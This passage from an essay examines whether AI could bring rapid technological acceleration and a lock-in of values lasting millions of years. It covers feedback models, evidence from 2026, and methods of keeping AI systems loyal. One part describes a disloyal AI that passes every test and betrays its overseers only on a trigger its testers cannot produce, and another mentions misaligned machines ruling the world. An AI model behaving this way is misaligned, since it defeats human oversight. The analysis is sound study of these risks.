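A discount rate changes the ranking. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts and found that over three-quarters would accept a rate of 2 per cent a year for long-term public projects. That rate partly reflects the expectation that later generations will be richer, so applying it to v(t) would be a mistake. The relevant part is pure time preference, for which the most common answer was zero, the median 0.5 per cent and the mean 1.1 per cent, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018).

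At 0.5 per cent a year, the future in the worked example is worth about 558 instead of nearly ten million. The 999,000 years on the plateau contribute only about 2 per cent of that. The table shows how much each change adds.

| Change | No discounting | 0.5% a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skipping the rise, fixed end date | +4,500 | +1,442 |
| Skipping the rise, end 1,000 years earlier | −5,500 | +1,442 |
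| 1% enhancement | +99,955 | +5.6 |
| Survival raised from 80% to 81% | +99,955 | +5.6 |

With discounting, skipping the rise is by far the best of these changes, and the earlier end no longer matters. Someone who discounts in this way would accept up to a 72 per cent chance of immediate extinction in return for reaching the plateau at once, compared with at most 0.045 per cent for someone who doesn't discount. Growiec and Prettner find the same contrast in their model. Without discounting, a future in which humans never die out always beats one in which they do, but with discounting, early growth can outweigh even certain extinction later.

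Rates far below 0.5 per cent have the same effect. In the example, skipping the rise is better than a 1 per cent enhancement at any rate above roughly 0.002 per cent a year. A continuing risk of extinction also acts like a discount rate, because it makes later value less likely to exist. If civilisation faced a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction every year for ever, even someone with no pure time preference would prefer skipping the rise to the enhancement. The case for caring mainly about the later level therefore depends both on rejecting pure time preference and on the risk eventually becoming very low.

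Concern for people now alive also favours speed, because none of them would live to see the plateau in the example unless something brought it forward. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only their interests. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could hold their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If launching the superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises their life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

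Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should accept a risk that high. He notes that few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and he adds models in which extra years count for less and waiting makes the technology safer. In many of these models, the best delay is a few years at most, but it can be much longer if the danger is great and safety improves slowly.

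In Bostrom's model, discounting can favour delay. If a successful launch only lengthens life, most of the benefit is centuries away but the risk of dying at the launch is immediate, so impatient people would wait longer. If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting favours launching sooner, because impatient people want to reach that life early. In the worked example, discounting favours hurrying because the improvement starts at once and the harm comes a million years later.

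Bostrom warns at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper leaves out important factors, including the risk to humanity's long-term future. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström still reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who cares only about people now alive would still need to consider how likely the launch of superintelligence is to kill those people, but would have little reason to ask whether a singularity would change the course of civilisation over the next million years.

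## Whether rapid acceleration is likely

The acceleration premise requires AI to make research much faster, for long enough to produce decades' worth of technological change. Most people who expect this argue that AI will do the research that improves AI, creating a feedback loop. Much of the dispute is about the size of two numbers in economists' simple model of such loops.

### The feedback model

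Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given set of computers can do with it, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. In the model, A grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) shows how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) shows how quickly good ideas run out. The larger it is, the more effort each further percentage improvement takes.

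The economist Charles Jones devised the original version in 1995 to describe human research. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, growth gradually slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep progress steady.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research those computers can do, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the equation makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and the percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, because each doubling of the artificial workforce more than makes up for the increased difficulty of finding new ideas. If λ is smaller than β, the extra workers help,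 but growth still slows.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times the last | 5.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 0 | same as the last | 10 years | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times the last | 20 years | 81 years |

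When λ − β is 0.2, the successive doubling times are 1, 0.87, 0.76, … years, which add up to about 7.7 years. In the model, A becomes infinite at that point.

The first ten doublings wouldn't look like a singularity in any row of the table. Between 2019 and 2026, human researchers cut the time needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, about 700-fold, which is nearly ten doublings in seven years. The rows differ much more over the next ten doublings, which take less than two years in one row and most of a lifetime in another.

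Small errors in the estimates of λ and β would therefore change the forecast completely. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that measurements of AI ability are too rough to show which side of such a boundary a real process is on. He also points out that a rise in A lets the same computers run more workers of the same quality, not more intelligent ones, so he thinks "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name. The model may be too cautious, since machines could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent.

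### What would stop the curve

In the equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, humans or AI systems have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the *generation time*. For A to become infinite by a certain date, infinitely many cycles must happen before then, so the generation time has to shrink rapidly towards zero. Solomonoff's example works because each cycle takes half as long as the last. If a cycle can never take less than, say, a week, A will stay finite however much each cycle adds.

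Ord thinks a minimum of this kind very likely exists. Inventing a replacement for the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. Engineers can change a model's *scaffold*, the software that supplies it with tools and instructions, in seconds, but the gains from this are limited while the model stays the same.

A minimum cycle time wouldn't necessarily make growth slow. If each cycle took a month and made the software 10 per cent more efficient, efficiency would roughly triple every year, which is close to some estimates of the present rate. With a 50 per cent gain per cycle, it would rise about 130-fold a year. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI was taking over from human researchers, settle at a constant but much higher rate, and then level off. It could level off well below the best possible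 mind, because silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data all have limits.

Other shortages could slow growth much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. If a million artificial researchers had to share the same computers, many of them might spend most of their time waiting for results. Two of Cunningham's co-authors have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but their findings were inconclusive. Data and human judgement could also run short.

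If AI can improve only part of the process, growth may come in spurts. For example, if training a model involves two tasks that need equal amounts of computing power, and AI finds a way to do one of them with almost none, the total needed falls by about half. Progress then stops until AI can improve the other task too.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence. What he doubts is that their intelligence would then grow so fast for so long, and he gives five reasons:

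1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Showing that such growth is physically possible is not enough.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research in the United States led to more than 40 approved drugs, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.
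3. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster.
4. Resources and the laws of physics set limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across, pushing more energy through them makes them overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
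5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad then argues that the two leading philosophical defences of the singularity don't overcome these doubts. Chalmers relies on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he says that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important.

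Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still to be made, so it can't show that the same proportion would hold through many generations of machines. He also thinks the example confuses intelligence with a talent for design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they couldn't have designed a computer.

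Bostrom models the growth rate of a machine's intelligence as the skilled effort that goes into improving it divided by its *recalcitrance*, meaning how much effort each further improvement takes. His argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He bases this on computers having doubled in capacity about every 18 months while the effort behind them stayed roughly constant. But the effort needed to keep up that pace in semiconductors rose about eighteenfold, so recalcitrance was rising. Bostrom also suggests that machines could improve quickly by reading more or by running on better hardware. Thorstad finds this plausible but sees no reason to expect such gains to continue long enough to produce an explosion.

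### How far the objections reach

The feedback model already includes diminishing returns, as β. They prevent acceleration only if they outweigh the growth of the artificial workforce. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar reply in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review of the economic arguments, and Thorstad's own semiconductor example illustrates the point.

If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about three-million-fold. Over the same period, research effort had to rise eighteenfold to sustain that pace. For growth to stay steady in the model, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so β/λ = ln 18 / ln 3,000,000, or about 0.19. Had research effort grown in proportion to the number of transistors, as it might if the chips themselves did the research, progress would have accelerated sharply despite the eighteenfold fall in research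 productivity. This is only an illustration, because making better chips also takes factories and physical tests, which more thinking can't replace.

Acceleration is more likely if AI also earns money to pay for more computers. The workforce then grows faster than the software improves, and growth can accelerate even when β is larger than λ. But this second loop would be slower because it depends on building factories and power stations.

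Historical evidence suggests that AI software is much closer than chips to the boundary at λ/β = 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio for software at roughly 1. In a 2025 report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. They also considered systems that shorten their own training time, although Ord expects that time to reach a minimum.

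Ord's discussion of measurement weakens the argument from linear gains in performance. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Whether chess computers have improved linearly or exponentially therefore depends on whether one measures ratings or odds. This is also a problem for people who predict explosive growth in intelligence, since they have to say which scale they mean.

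The bottleneck objection is strong against growth through many orders of magnitude, but weaker against a century of research in ten years, which needs only a tenfold speed-up. Even that would be hard to achieve in Thorstad's example, where AI can speed up only nine-tenths of the work. That part would have to take almost no time. If AI made it ten times faster, the whole would be only about five times faster.

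### The evidence from 2026

In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading figures in the industry thought the singularity had arrived, in the sense that machines had begun to accelerate their own evolution. They may well be right under so weak a definition, but most technologies contribute something to their own improvement. Computers, for instance, have helped engineers design better computers for decades. The likelihood of rapid acceleration depends on how strong this feedback has become.

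GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a September 2026 paper by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others. According to the summary, AI systems completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

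Anthropic calls its measure the R&D Automation Index and used its own models to rate the work, which is a reason for some caution about the 26 per cent. The company has also found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two results are consistent. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of only about a third. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work. The speed-up could be larger if AI also ran many experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried.

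Spending on AI has risen even faster. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The chart doesn't measure how much the research improved.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures results more directly. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the recent doubling time closer to four months.

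In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the series can't show whether progress has accelerated again. Ord raises the further difficulty that a model that stopped making mistakes on tasks like these would have an infinite time horizon but might still be worse than people at other things, such as learning from a few examples.

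The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. It has since risen by a steady 14 or 15 points a year, with no clear sign of a second acceleration by September 2026. That is evidence against a strong feedback loop so far, because researchers got far more help from AI in 2026 than in 2024. As with chess, though, steady growth on one scale could be exponential growth on another.

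METR has also tested AI agents on a real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that each 1 per cent gain had taken people roughly 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on improving an already highly optimised version. AI agents have so far contributed little to the contest.

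*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. Several prominent researchers think AI has so far found only the easiest improvements, the low-hanging fruit. If so, each better agent may bring a burst of improvements without a lasting increase in the pace of progress.

But AI may also be getting better at choosing what to work on, which many consider the hardest part of research to automate. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025.

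### Putting numbers on the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to combine this evidence. They multiply three quantities, and if the product is greater than 1, AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or computers.

- The *return to research* is the same as λ/β in the simple model. They estimate it at 1, because AI software has become about three times as efficient each year and research effort has also roughly tripled each year.
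- The *effect of efficiency on capability* is about 6.5. This means that making software 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 6.5 points.
- The *effect of capability on research* is the proportional increase in research effort that each extra point brings. Almost nobody has measured this.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, acceleration would sustain itself if each point on the index increased research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently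 strong enough", although it seems to be getting stronger.

Different inputs could reverse this result. The researchers think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent per point. But they also cite one estimate that AI software becomes ten times as efficient each year, not three. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, which a gain of 9 per cent would exceed. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

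Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors are more worried. According to GovAI's summary of their paper, preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, and compress years of AI progress into months or less. But the paper also treats an explosion as uncertain. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, lists the same obstacles that Thorstad and Cunningham describe: limited hardware, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns. The researchers of 2026 disagree mostly about how much these obstacles would slow progress.

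### What forecasters expect

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that doesn't mainly involve physical work. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent and, if it does arrive by then, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, expected it in 2047.

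Researchers at AI Futures, a group that publishes detailed AI scenarios, expect much faster progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that METR's horizons double every four to four and a half months. If horizons kept growing at that rate from 16 hours in March 2026, they would reach a working month (about 170 hours) around the middle of 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in the second half of 2028.

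The forecasts differ partly because the two groups are predicting different things. An AI system could complete a year-long programming project and still perform worse than a good lawyer or manager, so both groups could be right. But the Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Two forecasts bear indirectly on whether acceleration is likely. In a pilot study in August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters whether growth in *effective compute* (computing power combined with software efficiency) would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Clark said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI system that could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Even if such a system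 is built, acceleration wouldn't automatically follow, because the successor might be only slightly better or might take just as long to build as the last model did.

### How much acceleration the argument needs

AI could speed up research a great deal even if the feedback were too weak to keep growth accelerating. According to GovAI's summary, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. If automation increased the workforce a thousandfold, and λ were 0.5 and β 0.7, progress would at first be about 32 times as fast (the square root of 1,000). Because λ is smaller than β, progress would then slow, but software would have to double in efficiency about 25 times before progress returned to its old speed. If a doubling took a year before automation, all 25 would take less than seven years.

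This calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, which would probably end the process much sooner, but it shows that a fading burst could still be large enough to matter. Ord makes a similar point about a constant speed-up. If AI made its own development ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

A singularity-style transition would require faster progress across the rest of technology as well as in AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the rest of technology probably would speed up. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely, at least in the near future, that rapid gains will be confined to subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. Testing a new drug or battery takes longer, because the drug has to go through trials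 and the battery has to survive years of charging.

The wider economy shows little acceleration yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 business executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, respondents expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. People could also deliberately slow the process. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

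These delays make a century of progress in ten years look ambitious, and an intelligence explosion within months even more so. They matter less if the transition takes several decades. A century of change in thirty years would need only slightly more than a threefold speed-up, though that is still much faster than people who regard AI as a normal technology expect.

The wider argument probably holds even under this slower version. The inventions that could make an arrangement of power or values last would need to arrive close enough together that whoever is in control when the first appears may still be in control when the others do. Many political careers last thirty years, and some dictatorships last longer. But a slower transition would also give people more time to change course.

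## Whether any arrangement could last

Very few human institutions have lasted 2,000 years, which is 0.2 per cent of a million years. If an arrangement of power or values has a constant yearly chance h of ending, its probability of lasting a million years is (1 − h)^1,000,000. For that probability to be at least ½, h must be below about 1 in 1.4 million.

No past institution comes near this. Suppose an institution were robust enough to have an even chance of lasting 2,000 years. Its yearly chance of ending would be about 1 in 2,900, and its chance of lasting a million years would be ½⁵⁰⁰, or less than one in 10¹⁵⁰. The persistence premise requires a yearly risk that is about 500 times lower than 1 in 2,900 and stays low. Finnveden and colleagues make the most detailed case that AGI could bring this about.

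### What lock-in means

They call a feature of the long-term future *locked in* at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another is many independent groups sending colonists into space in different directions, so that nobody can ever again coordinate the whole of civilisation. Many other futures would then no longer be possible, even though nobody would rule the one that remained.

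Finnveden and colleagues are most concerned about *global value lock-in*. Before it happens, powerful people or machines might adopt any of a wide range of values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. To count as lock-in, this must last at least millions of years, though not necessarily for ever.

The probabilities in the definition are those of an observer, imagined by Finnveden and colleagues, who has watched millions of civilisations like ours develop. The observer knows how often each kind of institution survives but can't foresee the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born. Someone who knows less can then say that an institution has a 50 per cent chance of being very stable, meaning a 50 per cent chance that this observer would expect it to last.

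Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) uses a stricter definition, under which key aspects of the future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues reject it because it depends on who might make the change and which options they have. For example, if the machines guarding a constitution were designed to dislike amending it, they would be physically able to rewrite it but never would, and it is hard to say whether rewriting it would really be an option for them.

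The same difficulty arises with the ruler mentioned earlier, who could reform the world but never wants to. In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill adds that a locked-in future could still be full of change. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligence, its system of government might later change dramatically, but which country had won could still make the distant future better or worse.

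Finnveden and colleagues admit that the broader definition doesn't distinguish between a dictator who rashly imposes his first idea of a good society and a people who have thought about their values for centuries, would listen to a new argument, and are unlikely to hear one that changes their minds. Under this definition, lock-in can be good. An institution might also be stable against all but a few approved kinds of change, such as elections.

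### Keeping a record of values

An institution that wants to pursue the same values for millions of years first has to remember exactly what they are. Writing helps, but it leaves out too much. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a moral problem that a new technology has raised, because they didn't record enough of their views.

With AGI, the founders of an institution could store a whole mind, such as a computer emulation of a founder's brain or an AI system that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders. Whenever a question of interpretation came up, officials could start a fresh copy and ask it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

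An institution can correct errors in digital records by keeping several copies and going with the majority. If copies fail independently 1 per cent of the time, a majority of three fails about 0.03 per cent of the time and a majority of nine about one time in 80 million. The table estimates the effect over a long period, assuming that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption each year and that the institution compares the copies annually and replaces any bad ones.

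| Copies | Chance that a majority fails in a given year | Chance of avoiding this for a million years |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | practically zero |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 71% |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million | 99% |

Seven copies would be enough to beat the threshold of 1 in 1.4 million. The same method works for calculations if several machines carry out each step and pass on the most common answer. According to Finnveden and colleagues, the extra hardware this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Going from a million operations to a trillion would only double it.

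These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. A flood in one data centre doesn't affect the others, but a flaw in software that they all run, a war, or a traitor with access to every site could ruin all nine at once. If such an event had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, adding copies could not bring the yearly risk below that, and the chance of lasting a million years would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

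Finnveden and colleagues think it is fair to assume that small hardware faults are independent, but not larger disturbances. They propose scattering the copies across the Earth and eventually across space, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. But even if the copies survived intact, the machines that act on them could all change in the same way.

### Following the values without drift

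A stored set of values has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Human institutions have to rely on staff with aims of their own, including status and survival. An institution run by AGI could instead use machines that pursue only its goals, provided that people can solve the *alignment problem*, which is how to give AI systems the intended goals.

Nobody has solved the alignment problem yet, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. The machines don't need to be more intelligent than people. They don't have to compete with less trustworthy systems, because a dominant institution could ban those, so its engineers could use slow and expensive checks. The machines' values also need only be close to the founders' own. A founder might reasonably prefer one slightly imperfect transfer of values to a machine over thousands of imperfect transfers from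 parents to children. If nobody solves even the easier problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned machines to end up ruling the world, so ordinary human politics would probably not continue even then.

An AI system that starts with the right values could still lose them. Error correction prevents accidental changes to data, but not changes that result from processing the data correctly. A system that runs an institution has to keep learning about the world, and its values may be mixed up with its habits and beliefs, as human values seem to be, so learning could change them. The meaning of the concepts in its instructions may also change. For example, a system whose goal is to protect human beings will eventually have to decide whether an emulated brain is one of them.

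An institution could respond in several ways:

- It could frequently *reset* its systems to an earlier state that it has tested thoroughly.
- It could have them *supervised* by copies that have learned less and so have had fewer chances to drift.
- Before an important decision, it could start many fresh copies, present the evidence to each in a different order and see whether they *agree*.
- It could *test* its systems in simulated emergencies and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

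Testing could miss a disloyal system that behaves well in every situation the testers can create and betrays the institution only when it sees something they can't produce. That signal could be the prime factors of an extremely large number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. Extra supervision in unfamiliar situations might solve this problem, and so might tools that read a system's intentions directly. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for such tools could eventually have them.

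If all this failed, the institution could stop its systems from considering troublesome arguments. It could also ban philosophy, or halt technological progress so that new dilemmas never arose. Many founders would reject stability that required stagnation, but a fanatic might accept it.

This is the least certain part of the argument, because voting removes only random drift. Copies of one system share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so an argument that persuades one to abandon the founders' values may well persuade the rest. The case for stability is also theoretical so far, because nobody has yet had an AGI to observe. Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that if the machines can suffer, resetting and interrogating them might be a moral catastrophe in itself.

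### Surviving disasters and enemies

Natural disasters alone would probably end the institution before the million-year threshold if it were as fragile as present-day humanity. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that the chance of a natural disaster causing extinction or a collapse without recovery is about 1 in 10,000 per century. That is one in a million per year, which would give the institution a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

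They expect a civilisation of machines to be much harder to destroy. Biological diseases wouldn't affect it. Asteroid strikes and supervolcano eruptions threaten people everywhere mainly because the dust can block sunlight for years and kill crops, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy. The Sun sets the final natural limit on how long an institution could last on Earth, because it will make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years. The institution would have ample time to move to other stars before then.

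Finnveden and colleagues address the threat from human enemies by assuming that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. They discuss what could be done with such power, but not how likely anyone is to gain it. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to obey. If loyal machines did all the essential work, a strike or mutiny would no longer threaten the institution, so opponents would have to attack it.

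The institution could prevent attacks by assigning an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost around $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If the price fell by a factor of 100, a much richer world could easily afford the annual cost of about $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues report that computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade.

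Less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival military power, and from escaping into space to found a competing civilisation. It might not even need to censor its critics, because they couldn't overthrow it. The main uncertainty is cybersecurity. A single attack on a highly centralised world might disable everything at once, which is another way independent safeguards could fail together.

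Aliens are an exception, since they might be more powerful than any institution from Earth. But the models that Finnveden and colleagues cite suggest that civilisation will probably not meet any for billions of years.

### How confident the case is

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing values and preventing disruption solid, and those about alignment and drift somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't show they have identified every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether.

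Stability for trillions of years would be harder, because it would require space travel and might involve aliens or physical events that nobody can yet predict. Leaving aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long. They consider the case robust enough to justify at least a 20 per cent probability that this is feasible.

These judgements are about what would be possible if enough of the world's powers wanted it. The probability that such an institution will exist is lower, because somebody must also gain the necessary power and choose to use it this way. Finnveden and colleagues point out that most people might refuse to create an institution they couldn't later change. The 20 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how likely a singularity is to produce lock-in.

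### Other ways for values to last

An institution with total control of the world is the clearest case, but in Forethought's essay, MacAskill describes several other developments that could make values or power last much longer.

Indefinite lifespans would remove the need for rulers to hand over power. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the government, police and army with copies of himself. It isn't clear how much difference a longer life would make without the copies. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, because most dictators lose power for other reasons.

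People could also *design their successors*. Each generation now grows up with somewhat different values from its parents, but the makers of AI systems could choose their systems' values, and parents might one day be able to choose their children's. A dictatorship that did this might need no surveillance, because its citizens would sincerely support it. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas take their place. If moral progress works in the same way, then even in a democracy, a generation that designed its successors to share its opinions might end that progress.

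Self-modification would allow people to make their own values permanent. A religious believer might remove any capacity for doubt, and a party member might prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. Some preferences would also last because the people who held them would have no motive to change them. Someone who chose to want to obey a particular teacher, and to want to keep wanting this, would not want to reverse the change.

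New technology has been one of the main causes of past upheavals. Farming helped produce more hierarchical societies, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Once civilisation reached *technological maturity*, there would be no further inventions to upset the existing arrangement.

*Defence-dominance* means that holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways round them, but at technological maturity nobody would invent a new weapon to end it. Rival powers could then each keep their territory indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this might apply to star systems, in which case how people first divided them could determine who held them forever.

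Two rival countries could also make an agreement permanent by building military and police machines that obey it, if each could inspect the other's machines. Neither would have to conquer the other or trust its future leaders.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values might stabilise even without deliberate effort in a world with mature technology, very long lives and AI systems that people can easily align with any goal. AI systems would also have to be equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals, so that no set of values had a competitive advantage.

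### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill uses the term *lock-in escape velocity* for a process in which each period in power gives them time to secure a longer one. A world government might at first secure its power for only ten years. It could use those years to develop the means to stay in power for another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on.

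If the periods kept doubling, 17 of them would add up to more than a million years. A government with a 96 per cent chance of surviving each one would have about an even chance of surviving them all. With a 90 per cent chance each time, it would still have about a 17 per cent chance. A government that could never secure more than ten years at a time would have to succeed about 100,000 times in a row to last a million years.

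This argument depends mostly on the periods doubling in length. The seventeenth period would last about 655,000 years, so a 4 per cent risk over that time means a yearly risk of about 1 in 16 million. Escape velocity explains how a regime could reach such a low risk gradually, but it gives no independent reason to think the risk can fall that far. Whether it can still depends on the arguments about drift and disruption.

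The idea does show that the decisive moment could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill suggests the US Constitution could prove to be an example, if AGI one day enforces its liberal values. A singularity would also give leaders an urgent reason to start stabilising the world. If wars and shifts of power sped up along with technology, even a ruler who only wanted to die peacefully in office would have to make the world far more stable than it is now. Once the necessary systems were in place, keeping them running for longer might take little extra effort.

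### History as constant flux

The simplest objection is that past arrangements have always changed, and the many predictions of permanence have always been wrong. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it.

MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel is spinning, but it always lands in a slot. The comparison shows only that a long period of movement can end. Whether history will also settle depends on what has been causing the changes.

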